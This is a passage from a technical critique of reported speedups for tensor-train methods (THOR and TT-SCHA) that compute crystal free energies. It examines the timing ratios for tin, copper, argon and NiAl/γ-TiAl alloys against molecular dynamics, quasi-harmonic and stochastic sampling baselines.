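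Truong and colleagues do not describe the hardware, and several other omissions affect the ratio:

- They used some molecular dynamics to create the starting configurations for the tensor-train calculation, but do not say whether the 5 core-hours include it. If they don't, 82 short runs of less than four core-minutes each would double the tensor-train cost and halve the ratio to 256.
- They do not say whether they reused the energies along a fiber at all temperatures. If they recalculated them each time, the method could be considerably faster than 5 core-hours suggests.
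- They do not say how precise the reference had to be. One step of the 25 K grid corresponds to an error of about 1.8 meV per atom in the free-energy difference. In the Calphy developers' test on iron, a 50-picosecond switch was precise to 0.1 meV. If the tin runs were anywhere near that precise, a much smaller crystal would have been enough for this comparison.

### Copper and argon

No speedup ratio has been published for copper or argon, and a large one is unlikely for copper. The copper reference was an ordinary molecular dynamics run of 20,000 steps with about 256 atoms. On Alexandrov and Petsev's workstation, 120,000 steps for a 250-atom NiAl crystal took 26 seconds. The copper potential has a similar form, so a copper run should take about 5 seconds on one core, and THOR also takes "seconds".

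The tensor train could still be faster, because it can reuse the same 200 or so energy calculations at every temperature for a given density, but this would save only a few seconds per temperature. For argon, the neural network makes each energy calculation slower in both methods, and rank two requires more calculations than rank one.

### The alloy comparison

Alexandrov and Petsev documented their timings for NiAl and γ-TiAl much better, and the ratios are again between 400 and 500. But these ratios do not confirm the tin figure, because TT-SCHA is a different calculation from the 2025 method.

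The reference for each alloy consisted of 17 stages, all for 65,536 atoms:

- one run to set the volume
- one to choose the spring stiffnesses of the Einstein crystal
- ten for the Frenkel–Ladd free energy at 600 K
- five for the energy and pressure at temperatures from 600 to 1000 K

According to the program's logs, this took 4.63 × 10⁵ core-seconds (129 core-hours) for NiAl and 4.11 × 10⁵ for γ-TiAl, or about two hours each on 64 cores. The whole NiAl reference took about as many core-hours as four of the 82 tin sweeps. The team also ran two higher temperatures but correctly left that computing time out of the ratio.

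One TT-SCHA run over the same five temperatures took 1.11 × 10³ core-seconds for NiAl and 0.83 × 10³ for γ-TiAl. The speedups are 417 and 495, rounded to 420 and 500 in the abstract.

These ratios are for one run, but the published accuracy figures are averages over three runs with different starting pivots. Three runs take three times as much computing time, which lowers the ratios to 139 and 165. A single run is nearly as good for the free energy, which hardly depends on the pivots. For the energy and entropy, Alexandrov and Petsev recommend at least three runs, so the lower ratios are the fair comparison for those quantities.

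The TT-SCHA total for each temperature includes calculations at three volumes, which are needed only to compute the pressure. Without the pressure, one volume would be enough, and the ratio for a single NiAl run would rise to about 1,250.

### Smaller crystals and pressure alone

The speedup depends heavily on the task. The table converts all the published computing times to core-seconds. A ratio below one means molecular dynamics took less computing time.

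| Task | Simulation | Tensor trains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin phase diagram, 2025 method | 9.2 × 10⁶ | about 1.8 × 10⁴ | about 512 |
| NiAl, 65,536 atoms, five temperatures, one run | 4.63 × 10⁵ | 1.11 × 10³ | 417 |
| The same, three runs | 4.63 × 10⁵ | 3.3 × 10³ | 139 |
| γ-TiAl, 65,536 atoms, five temperatures, one run | 4.11 × 10⁵ | 0.83 × 10³ | 495 |
| The same, three runs | 4.11 × 10⁵ | 2.5 × 10³ | 165 |
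| NiAl free energy, 128 atoms, one temperature | about 1,800 | about 1,100 | about 2 |
| NiAl pressure, 1,024 atoms, one temperature | 98–130 | 174–260 | 0.4–0.6 |
| γ-TiAl pressure, 1,024 atoms, one temperature | 69–97 | 125–224 | 0.3–0.7 |

The pressure comparison is the fairest of these, because both methods ran on the same workstation and had similar uncertainties of a few thousandths of a gigapascal. TT-SCHA took 1.4 to 3.2 times as much computation as molecular dynamics. Molecular dynamics gets the pressure from a single run, whereas TT-SCHA calculates the free energy at three volumes and works out how fast it changes with volume.

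For the free energy of the 128-atom cell, Alexandrov and Petsev write that the factor of about two "is not a speed advantage". They measured that timing with an earlier version of their program. The current version takes about 74 core-seconds per volume for an infinite crystal of NiAl, including 21 for the cubic term and 24 for the terms of order T³. It would be about 25 times faster than a single simulation run, using the same 1,800 core-seconds for the simulation, but the team did not publish this comparison.

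### How precision changes the ratio

The ratio falls from several hundred to 25 or less mainly because the large simulations were more precise. Their free energy has a statistical error of 0.004 meV per atom, compared with 0.023 meV per atom (3 meV for the whole cell) for the 128-atom chain that takes 1,800 core-seconds.

The number of atoms matters less than one might expect. A larger crystal takes longer to simulate, but each step also averages over more atoms. At a fixed error per atom, these two effects roughly cancel. Precision is what costs time: halving the error takes four times as much computing. (A small cell does need a correction for its size, which one can estimate cheaply from ideal springs.)

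The error in a tensor-train result comes from the approximation, so running the same calculation for longer doesn't reduce it. The speedup therefore depends on how long one chooses to run the simulation. If the simulation runs until its error is ten times smaller, the speedup becomes a hundred times larger, although the tensor-train result is unchanged.

The natural solution is to run the simulation only until it is as accurate as the tensor-train result. For the alloys, that accuracy is unclear because of the unexplained offset of about 0.12 meV per atom. If the offset is an error in TT-SCHA, an equally accurate simulation chain would need only about 70 core-seconds, the same as one TT-SCHA calculation, so there would be no speedup. If the error is in the large simulations, the corrected 128-atom test is a better guide. The difference in that test was only 0.026 meV per atom, close to the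 precision of the 1,800-second chain, and the speedup would be about 20-fold. Both estimates are for the free energy of NiAl at one temperature, and averaging three TT-SCHA runs would divide them by three.

### The choice of baseline

Both headline ratios are based on free energies from thermodynamic integration, which takes more computation than any other common molecular dynamics task. Calculating free energies is a legitimate use of the tensor-train method, and probably its best one, but the ratios don't apply to energies and pressures, the only quantities tested for copper and argon.

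For tin, the team chose a fairly efficient form of thermodynamic integration, with Calphy's continuous switching and temperature sweeps. The alloy reference used the older chain of ten simulations, but at only one temperature.

The tin team could still have avoided most of the 2,560 core-hours by using a pair of sweeps to find only the first point on the boundary, which would take 62 core-hours at the team's rate. Ordinary simulations of the two forms at that point give the differences in volume and enthalpy, and the Clausius–Clapeyron relation converts these into the slope of the boundary. One can then follow the boundary step by step without calculating another free energy. The later points need further runs, and errors accumulate with each step, but the total should be far below 2,560 core-hours.

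### Quasi-harmonic lattice dynamics

Neither paper reports a timing against the quasi-harmonic approximation, the standard fast method for crystals. For classical atoms, its free energy is

$$F(V,T) = U_0(V) + kT \sum_i \ln\frac{\hbar\,\omega_i(V)}{kT},$$

where the sum runs over the vibrations of the crystal and ω_i is the frequency of each. To find the frequencies, a program moves one atom slightly and calculates the forces on all the others, which gives the stiffnesses of the springs and from them the frequencies. The program repeats this at several volumes to get the pressure.

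The quasi-harmonic method takes very little computing because symmetry reduces the work at each volume to one displaced atom in gray tin and two in white tin. The rank-one method needs a whole fiber of energies for each of those displacements, so the quasi-harmonic method requires fewer energy or force calculations. It also includes the coupling between atoms, which rank one leaves out. However, it omits the change in the shape of the energy well at large amplitudes, which rank one partly captures.

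The developers of the tin potential had already published a quasi-harmonic transition temperature at zero pressure. Truong and colleagues could have extended that calculation to other pressures and plotted the results beside their own boundary. The 2025 method would probably be no faster than this baseline, so the two approximations would have to be compared on how closely they matched the full simulations.

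TT-SCHA takes more computing than a quasi-harmonic calculation because, even when it starts from the same springs, it must then adjust them to the thermal motion. But it is more accurate in hot crystals, as the thermal expansion of γ-TiAl at 1000 K showed. Alexandrov and Petsev compared the expansion values but not the computing times.

### Random sampling of the same springs

The closest alternative to TT-SCHA is the stochastic version of the self-consistent harmonic approximation, which samples random arrangements of the atoms. Alexandrov and Petsev used such sampling to check their integrals but did not report how much computing time it took.

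Their data allow a rough estimate of how long random sampling would take. For 54 atoms of NiAl at 300 K, 40,000 random arrangements gave the average pressure to within 1.2 MPa. That is about half the scatter that different starting pivots typically cause in TT-SCHA, although the TT-SCHA figure is for hotter, infinite crystals. If calculating the energy and forces of one arrangement takes as long as one step of molecular dynamics, the 40,000 arrangements would take about 2 seconds on one core. The full calculation would take longer, because the sampling has to be repeated, or at least reweighted, while the springs settle.

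Tensor trains do better than sampling on quantities that are more sensitive to noise. Sampling the same 40,000 arrangements left an error of about 1.5% in the matrix of spring stiffnesses. Sampled estimates of the cubic term's contribution to the pressure differed from the tensor-train values by up to 20%. The team has not published a timing comparison at equal accuracy for the complete free energy, which would show whether this advantage justifies the more complicated method.

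### What counts as matching accuracy

The release says that THOR is faster "without loss of accuracy", but Truong and colleagues (2025) set no numerical standard for this. The evidence for all three materials is agreement on a plot, and only the tin plot comes with a ratio.

In 2026, by contrast, both alloys met the limits that Alexandrov and Petsev had set beforehand for the free energy, energy and entropy, so those ratios are much easier to interpret. The timed runs also calculated the pressure, which had no such limit.

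Meeting the free-energy limit of 0.15 meV per atom shows only that a result is accurate enough. The simulations in the alloy comparison were nearly 40 times more precise than that limit required, and the speedup ratio includes all of their computing time.
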